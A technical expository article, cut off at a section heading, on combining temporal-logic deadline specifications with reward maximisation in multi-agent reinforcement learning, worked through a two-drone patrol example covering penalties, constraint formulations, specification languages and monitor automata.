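# Enforcing temporal-logic safety specifications while maximising reward in multi-agent reinforcement learning

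## The problem: earning reward under a requirement about time

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment. Engineers who use it for robots often want the team to earn as much reward as it can while meeting a requirement about time, for example that some robot inspects every site at least once in every ten steps. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events, can express this requirement as a formula, called the specification. The formula is either true or false of any run of the team, so a computer can check it mechanically. The hard part is finding behaviour that makes the formula true and still earns a high reward.

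Such requirements arise in persistent surveillance, where a robot has to keep returning to every part of an area. Nenchev and Sotiriadis (2026), in *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance*, name ocean monitoring and forest fire detection as uses. They give each part an uncertainty that shrinks while the robot observes the part and grows while it does not, and the mission requires every uncertainty to stay within its limit. The limit in effect sets a deadline for the robot's next visit. In their worked example, uncertainty grows by at most 15 per cent per step and the limit is 4, so a part that the robot leaves at uncertainty 1 can pass the limit as early as the tenth step.

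### One agent, then a team

The standard model for a single agent is the Markov decision process. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability $P$, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The environment then samples the next state $s_{t+1}$ from $P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$ and gives the agent the reward $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. "Markov" means that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the learning problem, the agent does not know $P$ in advance and must discover the consequences of its actions by taking them.

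A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In its simplest form, it gives each action a probability that depends only on the current state; a more general policy may use the whole history of the run. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The expected return is the average return over the randomness in the policy and the environment.

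With several agents the process becomes a Markov game. All agents choose at the same moment, and the combination of their choices, the joint action, fixes the probabilities of the next state. The game is cooperative when the agents pursue one common total. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write this total, the team return, as

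$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \sum_{i=1}^{n} R^i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where $\pi = (\pi^1, \dots, \pi^n)$ is the joint policy, one policy for each of the $n$ agents, and $a_t$ is the joint action. Joint actions multiply quickly. Two agents with three choices each have 9 of them, and ten agents have 59,049.

Deployed robots often cannot consult a central controller at every step. Under decentralised execution, each agent chooses its actions from its own observations, although training may have used every agent's data. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes this combination of centralised training and decentralised execution as the most common arrangement in the field. Decentralised execution makes the problem much harder in the worst case. An algorithm can solve an ordinary finite-horizon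 Markov decision process optimally in time polynomial in its size, but the same task is NEXP-complete for a team whose members each see only part of the state. Amato describes this complexity as essentially doubly exponential.

### Two drones and a deadline

A small example illustrates most of the ideas. Three places lie in a line in the order A, C, B. Two drones start at C, and at each step each drone stays put or moves to an adjacent place. A drone earns 1 for every step it spends at C and nothing at A or B. The deadline requirement is that A and B must each have a drone present at least once in every $k$ consecutive steps.

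Without the requirement, both drones stay at C and the team earns 2 per step. (For long runs, the average reward per step is easier to handle than a discounted sum; $(1-\gamma)J$ approaches it as $\gamma$ nears 1.) With the requirement, the best long-run rate is $2 - 2/k$. No policy can do better, because if the run is divided into blocks of $k$ steps, each block contains $2k$ drone-steps. At least one of these must be at A and another at B, which leaves at most $2k - 2$ at C, or $2 - 2/k$ per step. The team reaches this rate if the first drone repeatedly spends $k-1$ steps at C and one at A, and the second does the same with B. Both sites are next to C, so travel takes no extra steps.

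The same calculation applies to a lone drone, which has $k$ drone-steps per block, so its best rate is $1 - 2/k$. It must also visit B between one visit to A and the next, and the round trip A, C, B, C, A takes four steps. A lone drone therefore cannot meet the requirement when $k$ is below 4, whereas two drones starting at C can meet it from $k = 2$.

| $k$ | Two drones, reward per step | One drone, reward per step |
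|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | impossible |
| 3 | 1.33 | impossible |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The requirement also changes what information a policy needs. Without it, staying at C is good enough, and that rule depends only on the drones' positions. At $k = 4$, the best schedule has both drones at C on several steps of each round. On some of those steps both should stay, and on another, one drone should leave, so their positions alone don't determine the right action. A rule without memory or randomness earns at most 4/3 per step under this deadline, by sending one drone to A, then the other to B, then resting both at C for a single step. To earn 1.5 per step, the drones need a record of how long ago each site was last visited. A monitor, a finite automaton that reads the run step by step, supplies this record.

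Decentralised execution causes no problem here as long as nothing unexpected happens. The drones can learn a shared timetable during training and follow it by counting steps, without seeing each other. Without a shared timetable, each drone might choose to look after A, leaving B unvisited.

### Three versions of the problem

"Maximise team return subject to the specification" leaves open how strictly the team has to satisfy it, and there are three common readings. Write $\varphi$ for the specification. Adalat and colleagues take the strictest one:

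$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{such that every run that can occur under } \pi \text{ satisfies } \varphi.$$

This is the every-run guarantee. The probability guarantee replaces the condition by $\Pr^{\pi}(\text{run satisfies } \varphi) \ge p$ for a stated $p$, such as 0.95. *Efficient control of multi-agent robust MDPs through tensor trees* (2026) poses this condition for a team whose dynamics are partly uncertain, and asks that it hold against every adversary who may settle the uncertain part; the problem there has no reward. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do combine a reward with a probability condition, that the system stay within a safe set over the whole horizon with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The expected-cost guarantee works with a number instead of a truth value. Each violation adds to a cost $c_t$, and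 the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

for a budget $d$. For a deadline the natural cost is 1 for every step at which a site is overdue, that is, has had no visit in the last $k$ steps.

In calm air the drones can satisfy all three conditions and still earn $2 - 2/k$, but with a little wind the conditions differ in what they allow. Suppose the drones start at A and B, $k = 4$, and one in ten attempts to leave C for a site fails, leaving the drone at C for that step. Once a drone leaves A, it is possible, though unlikely, that every attempt to return fails until the deadline has passed. The only policies that satisfy the specification on every run therefore keep one drone at A and the other at B for ever. They earn 0 per step, compared with the calm-air optimum of 1.5.

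Suppose the drones ignore the risk and set out for their sites at the last possible moment. They earn about 1.51 per step, slightly more than in calm air, because a drone held at C by the wind keeps earning there. Each site is overdue on 2.7 per cent of steps, which gives about five overdue steps across the two sites in a 100-step mission, so the policy stays within an expected-cost budget of 6. But the specification requires all 48 visits to be on time, and each is on time with probability 0.9, so the team satisfies it on only about 0.6 per cent of missions.

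A policy can also satisfy the specification with high probability and still exceed the budget for average overdue steps. Suppose the team tosses a biased coin at the start, then stays at A and B for the whole mission with probability 0.95 and otherwise flies to C and remains there. This policy satisfies the specification with probability 0.95. The other 5% of missions have 192 overdue steps each, so the average is 9.6, which exceeds the budget of 6.

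Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, link the two conditions using the fact that the probability of any violation is at most the expected number of violations. An expected-cost budget of 0.05 overdue steps per mission therefore ensures at least 95 per cent satisfaction. This is usually stricter than necessary, since a single mission with many overdue steps can use up the budget for many missions. Mestres and colleagues also note that a suitable cost can imply the probability condition without being equivalent to it. Wachi and colleagues add that the probability condition is hard to optimise directly and that most work relies on approximations or special assumptions, which partly explains why expected cost is so popular.

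The strictest version is similar to requiring satisfaction with probability one. The two are equivalent for deadlines in a finite environment, because a missed deadline is evident after finitely many steps, and every finite sequence of events that can occur has positive probability.

The phrase "with high probability" may refer to the training rather than to the runs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$ over the randomness of learning, every policy chosen for execution keeps its expected cost within budget. This guarantee covers only expected cost, and the paper states that single runs may exceed the budget.

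### Why a fixed penalty does not settle the matter

The cheapest way to bring a requirement into reinforcement learning is to subtract a fixed amount $w$ from the reward for every overdue step and then run an ordinary algorithm. The drones show what this does. In calm air, let a drone visit its site every $m$ steps, with $m \ge k$. Each round costs one unit of reward for the visit and $w(m-k)$ in penalties, so the average loss per step is

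$$\frac{1 + w(m-k)}{m} = w + \frac{1 - wk}{m}.$$

If $w$ is greater than $1/k$, the loss is smallest at $m = k$ and the best policy meets the deadline exactly. If $w$ is smaller than $1/k$, the loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, and the best policy never visits the site. The threshold is 0.1 for a ten-step deadline and 0.25 for a four-step deadline. With $w = 0.15$, the optimal team always meets the ten-step deadline, but if an engineer shortens the deadline to four steps without changing $w$, the optimal team never visits either site.

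Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off between the objective and the requirement, but the level that the requirement prescribes does not appear in the problem. Engineers therefore have to search for a suitable coefficient, and each attempt takes a full training run. In one of their examples, where a network had to lose half of its parameters, the search took seven runs. They object to penalties for requirements that nobody is supposed to trade away, but not for soft preferences.

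*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no coefficient works. Its map is much like the drones' line, with a central place between two outer ones. The agent must spend at least a third of its time at each outer place and otherwise as much time as possible in the centre. It receives a reward of 1 per step in the centre and a fixed weight per step at each outer place. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the centre as often as the rules of movement allow. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent settles at that place for good. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same, so the reward does not favour the right one. A bonus for each step at A or B would affect the drones in the same way, and no such bonus would produce the shuttle that earns $2 - 2/k$. The penalty for overdue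 steps does better in calm air only because it depends on the time since the last visit.

Even with a coefficient on the right side of the threshold, the learned policy may break the requirement, because a learning algorithm rarely ends exactly at the optimum. With $k = 4$ and $w = 0.3$, the team that meets the deadline scores 1.5 per step, while a team that never visits A and serves only B scores 1.45. Training that comes within 4 per cent of the best possible score may thus produce a policy that breaks the requirement on every run, and the score alone will not show this. Adalat and colleagues accordingly regard reward penalties as insufficient for verifying that a deployed policy is safe.

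In the wind, the penalty $w$ has to be very large compared with the ordinary reward of 1 per step. A drone that leaves A, spends a step at C and then immediately tries to return earns 1.11 per excursion on average and adds 0.0011 overdue steps. For any $w$ below 1,000, the excursion increases the penalised return, so the penalised optimum includes runs that violate the specification. *CSPO* (2026) similarly notes that penalty methods often need large or problem-dependent coefficients, which make learning noisier and can make behaviour overly cautious.

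An algorithm can also adjust the penalty coefficient during training, in which case the coefficient is called a multiplier. This removes much of the search for a coefficient but doesn't change the kind of guarantee. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a case study on heating control, states that "the multiplier constrains the average, not each step". To control each step, a method has to intervene in the actions themselves. A shield does this by removing or replacing actions after which the team could no longer prevent a violation.

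### From the specification as goal to the specification as condition

Most of the first methods to combine temporal logic with reinforcement learning had no separate reward. The agent's only task was to maximise the probability of making a formula true. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hammond, Abate and colleagues, 2021) reports that every earlier method that covered full linear temporal logic or came with correctness guarantees handled only one agent and one formula.

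Hammond and colleagues' algorithm, Almanac, handles many agents and several formulas $\varphi^1, \dots, \varphi^m$. It looks for a joint policy that maximises the weighted sum of satisfaction probabilities, $\sum_j w_j \Pr^{\pi}(\varphi^j)$. It translates each formula into an automaton, trains the agents on the environment's state together with the automata's states, and gives a reward of 1 whenever an automaton is in an accepting state. It discounts future rewards only at those moments, so satisfying a formula slowly counts as much as satisfying it quickly. They prove that the algorithm converges to a locally or a globally optimal joint policy, depending on whether the agents use local or global policies. The proof assumes, among other things, that the state space is finite and that every combined state can be reached from every other under any policy. The second condition fits deadlines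 poorly, because a run that has missed one can never again count as having met them all, though Almanac's random restarts may reduce this problem.

Later work often still treats the specification as the goal. In *Logic-based Task Representation and Reward Shaping in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Doshi (2025) trains two centrally controlled agents and rewards them for progress through the automaton of a single task. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives each agent its own temporal objective, with an associated probability.

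In calm air, two drones that fly to A and B and stay there satisfy the deadline requirement with probability one but earn nothing. Two drones that shuttle on the four-step timetable also satisfy it with probability one, and they earn 1.5 per step. Almanac's objective ranks these two policies equally. The formulation of Adalat and colleagues distinguishes them because it uses the specification to decide which joint policies are admissible and the team return to choose among them.

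## Writing deadlines in temporal logic

A temporal-logic formula is true or false of a sequence of labels, so an engineer has to decide what the labels record. Each label is a set of atomic propositions, which are statements about a single step, such as "some drone is at A". A labelling function maps each state to the set of propositions that are true in it, so a run yields one set per step. Below, $a$ stands for "some drone is at A" and $b$ for "some drone is at B". If both drones start at C, the first flies to A and back, and the second flies to B as the first returns, the labels are $\varnothing, \{a\}, \{b\}$.

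### Linear temporal logic

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for verifying computer programs. It combines propositions using "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\land$), "or" ($\lor$) and four temporal operators.

| Operator | Name | True at step $t$ when |
|---|---|---|
| $X\varphi$ | next | $\varphi$ is true at step $t+1$ |
| $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ | until | $\psi$ is true at $t$ or some later step, and $\varphi$ is true at every step from $t$ until then |
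| $F\varphi$ | eventually | $\varphi$ is true at $t$ or some later step |
| $G\varphi$ | always | $\varphi$ is true at $t$ and every later step |

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. "Eventually", $F\varphi$, abbreviates $\text{true}\,U\,\varphi$, and "always", $G\varphi$, abbreviates $\neg F\neg\varphi$. For example, the "until" formula $\neg b\,U\,a$ is true of the runs in which some drone reaches A and no drone has been at B before that.

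For site A, the deadline requirement is

$$G\big(a \lor Xa \lor X^2a \lor \dots \lor X^{k-1}a\big),$$

where $X^j$ means $j$ "nexts" in a row. The bracket is true at a step if a drone is at A then or within the following $k-1$ steps, and $G$ extends this to every step of the run. The full specification for the two drones joins this formula to the same one for $b$ with an "and".

When time moves in discrete steps, as it does here, LTL can express a deadline of $k$ steps with its next operator. No LTL operator takes $k$ as a parameter, so the formula grows with the deadline. Vasile, Aksaray and Belta (2016), in *Time Window Temporal Logic*, write that LTL cannot describe tasks with explicit time constraints, which is too strong for discrete time. In continuous time, this encoding is unavailable because there is no next step.

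### Safety and liveness

The deadline requirement is a safety property because every run that violates it does so within a finite number of steps, and no later step can undo the violation. Here the violation is $k$ consecutive steps without a visit.

The shorter formula $GFa$ looks similar but is a liveness property, meaning that any finite sequence of steps can be extended to satisfy it. The formula is true when, at every step, a visit to A still lies ahead, so there must be infinitely many visits. No finite record can show that it is false, because even after a million steps without a visit, a drone may still go on to visit A infinitely often.

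Under the liveness formula $GFa \land GFb$, the drones can double the gap between visits each time, so their average reward tends to 2 per step, the same as with no requirement. The deadline lowers this average by $2/k$. With a discounted return, the liveness formula has no best policy, because waiting one more step at C before starting any plan that satisfies the formula always raises the return, but waiting forever violates it.

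If wind makes a drone fail one in ten of its attempts to reach A, a drone that keeps trying still gets there infinitely often with probability one. A run in which every attempt fails is still possible, so for $GFa$, unlike for deadlines, satisfaction with probability one is weaker than satisfaction on every run. A shield also has nothing to block under $GFa$ as long as A stays within reach, since no single action then rules out a later visit.

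### Time intervals and robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) attaches an interval to each temporal operator and replaces yes-or-no propositions with measurements. In the version that Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *STL-GO*, build on, an atomic statement is true when some function of the state is at least zero. The formula $F_{[c,d]}\varphi$ is true at step $t$ if $\varphi$ is true at some step from $t+c$ to $t+d$, and $G_{[c,d]}\varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ is true at all of them. For an episode of $T$ steps, numbered 0 to $T-1$, the deadline requirement becomes

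$$G_{[0,\,T-k]}\,F_{[0,\,k-1]}\,a.$$

The outer interval ends at $T-k$ because the last complete window of $k$ steps starts there. Zhao and colleagues calculate how far ahead a formula extends by adding the upper ends of its nested intervals, which here gives $(T-k)+(k-1)=T-1$, the last step of the episode.

Measurements make it possible to replace true and false by a margin, the robustness. Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *HYPRL*, give rules that follow the structure of the formula. A statement of the form "this quantity is below $c$" has robustness $c$ minus the quantity. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" and "always" take a minimum, and "or" and "eventually" take a maximum. If $m_s$ is the margin by which a drone is inside site A at step $s$, the robustness of the deadline requirement is

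$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le T-k}\ \ \max_{t \le s \le t+k-1} m_s .$$

Suppose site A is a circle of radius 1, and the margin is 1 minus the drone's distance from the centre. At steps 0 to 5, the drone is at distances 2, 0, 2, 3, 2 and 0, so its margins are $-1, 1, -1, -2, -1, 1$. With $k=4$ there are three windows. Each includes one of the two visits and has a maximum margin of 1, so the robustness is 1 and the run satisfies the specification. With $k=3$ there are four windows, and the one covering steps 2 to 4 has margins $-1, -2, -1$. Its maximum of $-1$ is the lowest of the four windows' maxima, so the robustness is $-1$ and the run violates the three-step deadline.

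The number shows how much error the drone can tolerate. The drone could misjudge its distance by any amount under one unit at every step and still meet the four-step deadline, because if every margin changes by less than 1, their minimum and maximum also change by less than 1.

Robustness is less useful for measuring lateness. The run above is one step late for $k=3$. If the drone had spent those three steps at distance 10, it would have been just as late, but the robustness would have been $-9$. The minimum also depends only on the worst window, so a run that misses one deadline by a margin of 1 scores the same as a run that misses all of them by that margin. This makes it hard for a learning algorithm to assign credit to individual agents' actions.

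For a team, "some drone is at A" is an "or" over drones, so its margin at each step is the largest margin of any drone. Add a second drone to the example:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First drone | −1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Second drone | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Some drone | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Neither drone meets the three-step deadline alone, and each has robustness $-1$. Together they have robustness 1, and they even meet a two-step deadline.

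### What happens at the end of an episode

Learning algorithms train on finite episodes, and small differences in how a language treats the last steps can change a specification completely. In *Multi-Agent Planning with Spatio-Temporal and Topological Constraints using STL-GO*, Paul, Kudalkar and colleagues (2026) count an "eventually" as false if its interval extends past the last step. Since "always" is defined as "not eventually not", it counts as true in the same case. For six steps and $k=4$, the correct formula is $G_{[0,2]}F_{[0,3]}a$. No run can satisfy the formula if the outer interval is extended to $[0,3]$, $[0,4]$ or $[0,5]$, because the last inner interval then extends past the last step. With an outer interval of $[0,6]$, every run satisfies it, including one in which both drones stay at C.

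LTL on finite traces keeps the operators of LTL but evaluates them on a run with a last step. In the version that Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *SLICR*, use, $X\varphi$ is false at the last step, whatever $\varphi$ is. At that step the bracket in the deadline formula therefore reduces to $a$, so every satisfying episode has to end with a drone at A. The formula for B likewise requires a drone at B. A lone drone, which can keep up a four-step patrol for ever, would thus fail on every finite episode. One extra term removes the problem:

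$$G\big(a \lor Xa \lor \dots \lor X^{k-1}a \lor \neg X^{k-1}\text{true}\big).$$

The last term is true exactly when fewer than $k$ steps remain. Finite traces also remove the difference between safety and liveness, since every formula is either true or false by the end of the episode. On a finite trace, $GFa$ means only that a drone is at A at the last step.

### Windows, durations and probabilities

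Bounded temporal logics are languages with explicit time limits. *Reinforcement Learning Under Probabilistic Spatio-Temporal Constraints with Time Windows* (Lin, Koochakzadeh and colleagues, 2023) lists bounded LTL, interval temporal logic and time-window temporal logic among them. In bounded LTL, the deadline requirement is $G^{\le T-k}F^{\le k-1}a$. Such a formula can be checked after a known number of steps, so Lin and colleagues can fix the episode length in advance and require each episode to satisfy the formula with a stated probability.

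Intervals in bounded LTL start at the present step, so translating a task into bounded LTL can lose its earliest start time. Vasile and colleagues translate "service A for 4 time units within $[3,8]$" as $F^{\le 4}G^{\le 4}A$. This formula also holds if the service begins at step 0.

Vasile and colleagues propose time-window temporal logic (TWTL) for tasks with a duration. It has three operators of its own. $H^dA$ means that A holds for $d$ time units, $[\varphi]^{[c,d]}$ means that $\varphi$ is satisfied within the window from $c$ to $d$, and $\varphi_1\cdot\varphi_2$ means that $\varphi_2$ follows $\varphi_1$. "Service A for 2 time units before 10" is written $[H^2A]^{[0,10]}$. The formula uses the same time limits as the task, whereas in STL the engineer must first subtract the duration from the deadline, so staying at A for 4 units within $[0,10]$ becomes $F_{[0,6]}G_{[0,4]}A$. *Robustness-Based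 Synthesis for Time Window Temporal Logic Specifications via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) applies the same operators to affine functions of the state.

Vasile and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of when the second window in a chain opens. In their example $[H^3A]^{[0,5]}\cdot[H^2B]^{[4,9]}$, a robot might finish its service at A at step 3. Under the formal definition, the count for the second window starts after the first window has closed, so the robot has to service B between steps 10 and 15. Under their translation into metric temporal logic, the count starts when the first task is completed, so the window runs from step 7 to step 12.

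The choice matters for recurring deadlines. Under the formal definition, a chain of ten-step windows requires one visit in steps 0 to 9, one in steps 10 to 19, and so on. A robot may then visit the site at steps 0 and 19, leaving it unvisited for the 18 steps in between, twice as many as the deadline allows. Under the other account, the clock restarts at each visit, as a recurring deadline requires.

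TWTL also measures lateness, which robustness does not. A temporal relaxation adds a number of steps $\tau$ to the end of each window. If a run satisfies the relaxed formula and every $\tau$ is zero or less, it also satisfies the original formula. A negative $\tau$ means the robot finished early. The first drone in the table needs $\tau=1$ to meet its three-step deadline, however far it strays between visits.

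Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts probabilities inside the formula. An example is

$$P_{\ge 1}\big[\,G\;P_{\ge 0.99}[\,F^{\le k-1}a\,]\,\big],$$

which is true if, from every state the team can reach, the probability that a drone is at A now or within the next $k-1$ steps is at least 0.99. Its truth depends on all possible continuations together, so a single run cannot satisfy or violate it. It is also weaker than it looks. Over 48 independent visits, a probability of 0.99 for each means that the team meets every deadline on only about 62 per cent of missions. PCTL requires a probability bound around every temporal operator, so it cannot directly express "the whole run meets every deadline with probability 0.95". For that, an engineer can put the probability outside an LTL formula, as the probability guarantee does.

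### Who may meet the deadline

None of the languages described so far has dedicated syntax for individual agents. Plain LTL or STL can still express a deadline that any agent may meet, if the labels describe the whole team and $a$ means "some drone is at A". The definition of team satisfaction can rule this out. Lin and Tron (2025), in *Adaptive Bi-Level Multi-Robot Task Allocation and Learning under Uncertainty*, use TWTL for tasks such as a pickup followed by a delivery, and count a formula as satisfied if at least one robot's own run satisfies it. This suits a task that one robot carries out from start to finish. Under this definition, the two drones in the table would fail the three-step deadline, because neither meets it alone.

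The language STL-GO, which Zhao and colleagues introduced, makes the choice explicit. It adds the operators $\mathbf{EX}$, "for some agent", and $\mathbf{FA}$, "for every agent", and an engineer can place them inside or outside the temporal operators:

$$G_{[0,T-k]}F_{[0,k-1]}\,\mathbf{EX}(\text{at A}) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbf{EX}\big(G_{[0,T-k]}F_{[0,k-1]}\,\text{at A}\big).$$

The formula on the left allows a different drone to make each visit, while the one on the right requires a single drone to make them all.

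$\mathbf{EX}$ only abbreviates a list of "ors", so the real addition is the graph operators. These work on graphs whose nodes are the agents and whose edges record, for example, who can communicate with whom. $\mathbf{In}$ counts the edges that arrive at an agent from neighbours satisfying some formula, and $\mathbf{Out}$ counts the edges that leave it towards such neighbours. Each is true if the count lies in a given range, and the engineer can also restrict the weights of the edges. For instance,

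$$G_{[0,T-k]}F_{[0,k-1]}\,\mathbf{EX}\big(\text{at A} \land \mathbf{Out}_{\text{comm},[1,\infty)}\,\text{true}\big)$$

requires that in every window some drone is at A while it has a communication link to at least one other.

An agent may not know enough to evaluate such a formula. Zhao and colleagues therefore give each agent a checking procedure that returns true, false or undetermined. If a formula requires two neighbours with a certain property and the agent has only one neighbour, it can conclude that the formula is false without knowing that neighbour's state. The procedure assumes that every agent knows the graphs.

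Paul and colleagues use STL-GO to plan for a search-and-rescue team, with a central planner and known, deterministic dynamics. For nine searching drones and three rescuers, a solver that only looks for a plan satisfying the specification took 1.7 seconds without graph operators and 16.5 seconds with three graphs. A second solver could also minimise the rescuers' path length, but it reached its time limit in every configuration they tried, even without graph operators. They leave learned policies for future work.

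### Languages that compare runs or strategies

Some requirements, called hyperproperties, apply to a set of runs rather than to each run separately. For example, if an intruder watches the drones' radio traffic and the patrol should remain unpredictable, then for every run there should be another with the same traffic but different visiting times at A. No LTL formula can express this, because an LTL formula describes a single run. HyperLTL can, because it puts quantifiers over runs, $\forall\tau$ ("for every run $\tau$") and $\exists\tau$ ("for some run $\tau$"), in front of an LTL formula.

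Hsu and colleagues apply these quantifiers to teams by letting each run variable stand for one agent's path. In their wildfire example, a firefighter must put out three fires and a medic must reach two victims. The medic must stay within two cells of the firefighter and may not enter a burning cell until the firefighter has been there. They write this as $\forall\tau_1\exists\tau_2.\,\psi$, meaning that for every firefighter path there is a medic path that satisfies all the requirements. Their method, HypRL, looks for a function that chooses the medic's path in response to the firefighter's, and uses the robustness of $\psi$ as the reward.

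A deadline that either drone may meet is expressible here too, with the choice of drone as an "or" inside the formula:

$$\forall\tau_1\forall\tau_2.\;G\bigvee_{j=0}^{k-1}X^j\big(\text{at A}_{\tau_1}\lor\text{at A}_{\tau_2}\big).$$

The quantifiers, however, pair every path of one drone with every path of the other. Suppose the drones toss a shared coin before take-off to decide which one visits A and which visits B. Every actual flight meets both deadlines. But the quantifiers also pair the first drone's path after heads with the second drone's path after tails. Both of these paths go to A, so neither drone visits B.

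Changing the second quantifier to $\exists$ causes a different problem. If $\tau_1$ ranges over every path the first drone could fly, it includes the path that stays at C throughout. The second drone then has to patrol both sites alone, so the requirement is achievable only from $k=4$, although two cooperating drones can manage $k=2$. Paul and colleagues also point out that HyperLTL requires all quantifiers to be at the front of the formula, so an engineer has to write any choice of agent that may vary over time as a long list of alternatives. On a ten-by-ten version of the wildfire task, their solver needed about 355,000 constraints for the HyperLTL formula and 2,400 for the STL-GO one, though much of the difference came from listing pairs of cells for the distance limit.

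HypRL maximises the probability of satisfying the specification but doesn't guarantee that every run will satisfy it. Hsu and colleagues compared it with a shield on four maps where two agents have to reach their goals without colliding. On the Pentagon map, HypRL's agents took 11.9 steps on average and the shielded agents took 75.2, but HypRL averaged 0.53 collisions and the shield had none. HypRL was also faster on another map but had collisions there too. On the remaining two maps, HypRL had no collisions.

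*HYPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to decentralised execution, where the medic can no longer see the firefighter's path. A neural network predicts that path from the medic's own observations. The paper illustrates the effect of the quantifiers with two sampled paths for each agent. One of the medic's paths fits both of the firefighter's, so the $\forall\exists$ formula has satisfaction probability 1, but one of the four pairs fails, which lowers the probability to 0.75 for the $\forall\forall$ formula.

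HyPOLE's most striking result is on a hard map of the video game StarCraft II, where its agents won about 60 per cent of games, compared with fewer than 5 per cent for agents trained with the usual reward. The formula in that test encouraged the agents to hold a narrow passage and used only "for all" quantifiers. The improvement is therefore evidence that writing a good tactic into the reward helps, but it is little evidence about whether mixing quantifiers helps.

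Strategy logic quantifies over strategies, that is, over rules for choosing actions. For the drones, the formula

$$\exists x\,\exists y.\,(\text{drone 1},x)(\text{drone 2},y).\,\varphi$$

states that there is a strategy $x$ for the first drone and a strategy $y$ for the second under which the team satisfies $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is the deadline requirement with $a$ as "some drone is at A", either drone may make each visit, and in calm air the formula is true from $k=2$. The cooperation that HyperLTL's "for all" ruled out is available again.

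Mixed quantifiers are useful when some of the agents are opponents. In Rafieioskouei and colleagues' example, a ship has to reach a harbour without meeting a pirate, and neither can see the other. No single ship strategy works against every pirate strategy, because the pirate can wait on whichever route the ship has chosen. For every pirate strategy, however, there is a ship strategy that works, because the ship can choose a route that avoids the pirate.

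The learning method SLICR accepts formulas that switch between "for all" and "there is" at most once. It maximises the probability of satisfaction when the strategies are drawn uniformly at random, which replaces "for all" with an average. A ship that succeeds with probability 0.95 on this measure may therefore still lose every time to one particular pirate.

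## Tracking the specification while the agents act

A lone drone that has to visit both A and B cannot do so reliably if its policy depends only on its position. A deterministic policy makes the same choice every time the drone is at C, so it sends the drone to at most one of the sites. A random policy can send it to both but still miss deadlines. If the drone tosses a fair coin at C to choose between A and B, it visits a site on every second step, but it breaks a ten-step deadline whenever the coin lands the same way five times in a row, which happens on about 82 per cent of 100-step missions. A drone that alternates between the sites meets even a four-step deadline on every run, and only has to remember which site it visited last.

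The drone's position and action are enough to predict where it will be next, but not whether it will miss the deadline at the next step. Extending the environment's state with the monitor's record of past visits restores the Markov property.

### A counter for each site

The monitor for site A counts the steps since the last visit. It starts at 0 and reads one label per step. If the label contains $a$ ("some drone is at A"), the count returns to 0, and otherwise it goes up by 1. After $k$ consecutive steps without a visit, the count reaches $k$ and the monitor enters a failure state that it never leaves. The monitor therefore has $k$ live states, the counts from 0 to $k-1$.

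Take a drone that is at A at steps 1 and 5, like the first drone in the earlier robustness example:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At A | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Monitor for $k=4$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Monitor for $k=3$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | failed | failed |

The run meets the four-step deadline but misses the three-step one at step 4, which matches the signs of its robustness values. A permanent failure state suits the every-run and probability guarantees. For the expected-cost guarantee, the monitor must keep counting overdue steps, so a late visit must return it from the last state to state 0.

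A second counter does the same for B. Write $q$ for the state of both counters together, $L(s')$ for the label of the next environment state and $\delta$ for the rule that updates the counters. The product state is the pair $(s,q)$, and its transition probabilities are

$$P^{\times}\big((s',q')\mid(s,q),a\big)=\begin{cases}P(s'\mid s,a)&\text{if } q'=\delta(q,L(s'))\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

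The right-hand side depends only on the current product state and the joint action $a$. A learning algorithm doesn't need to know $P$ to work with this process. It takes a step in the environment, reads the label and updates the counters. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes this construction as the natural approach to learning from logical specifications. In most of the work it discusses, the automaton also generates the reward. When the team already has its own reward, the monitor only has to track the requirement.

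With the counters available, a simple rule solves the two-drone problem. The first drone flies to A when A's counter is $k-1$, and otherwise stays at C or returns to it. The second drone does the same for B. In calm air, this rule earns the optimal reward of $2-2/k$ per step.

### How many product states there are

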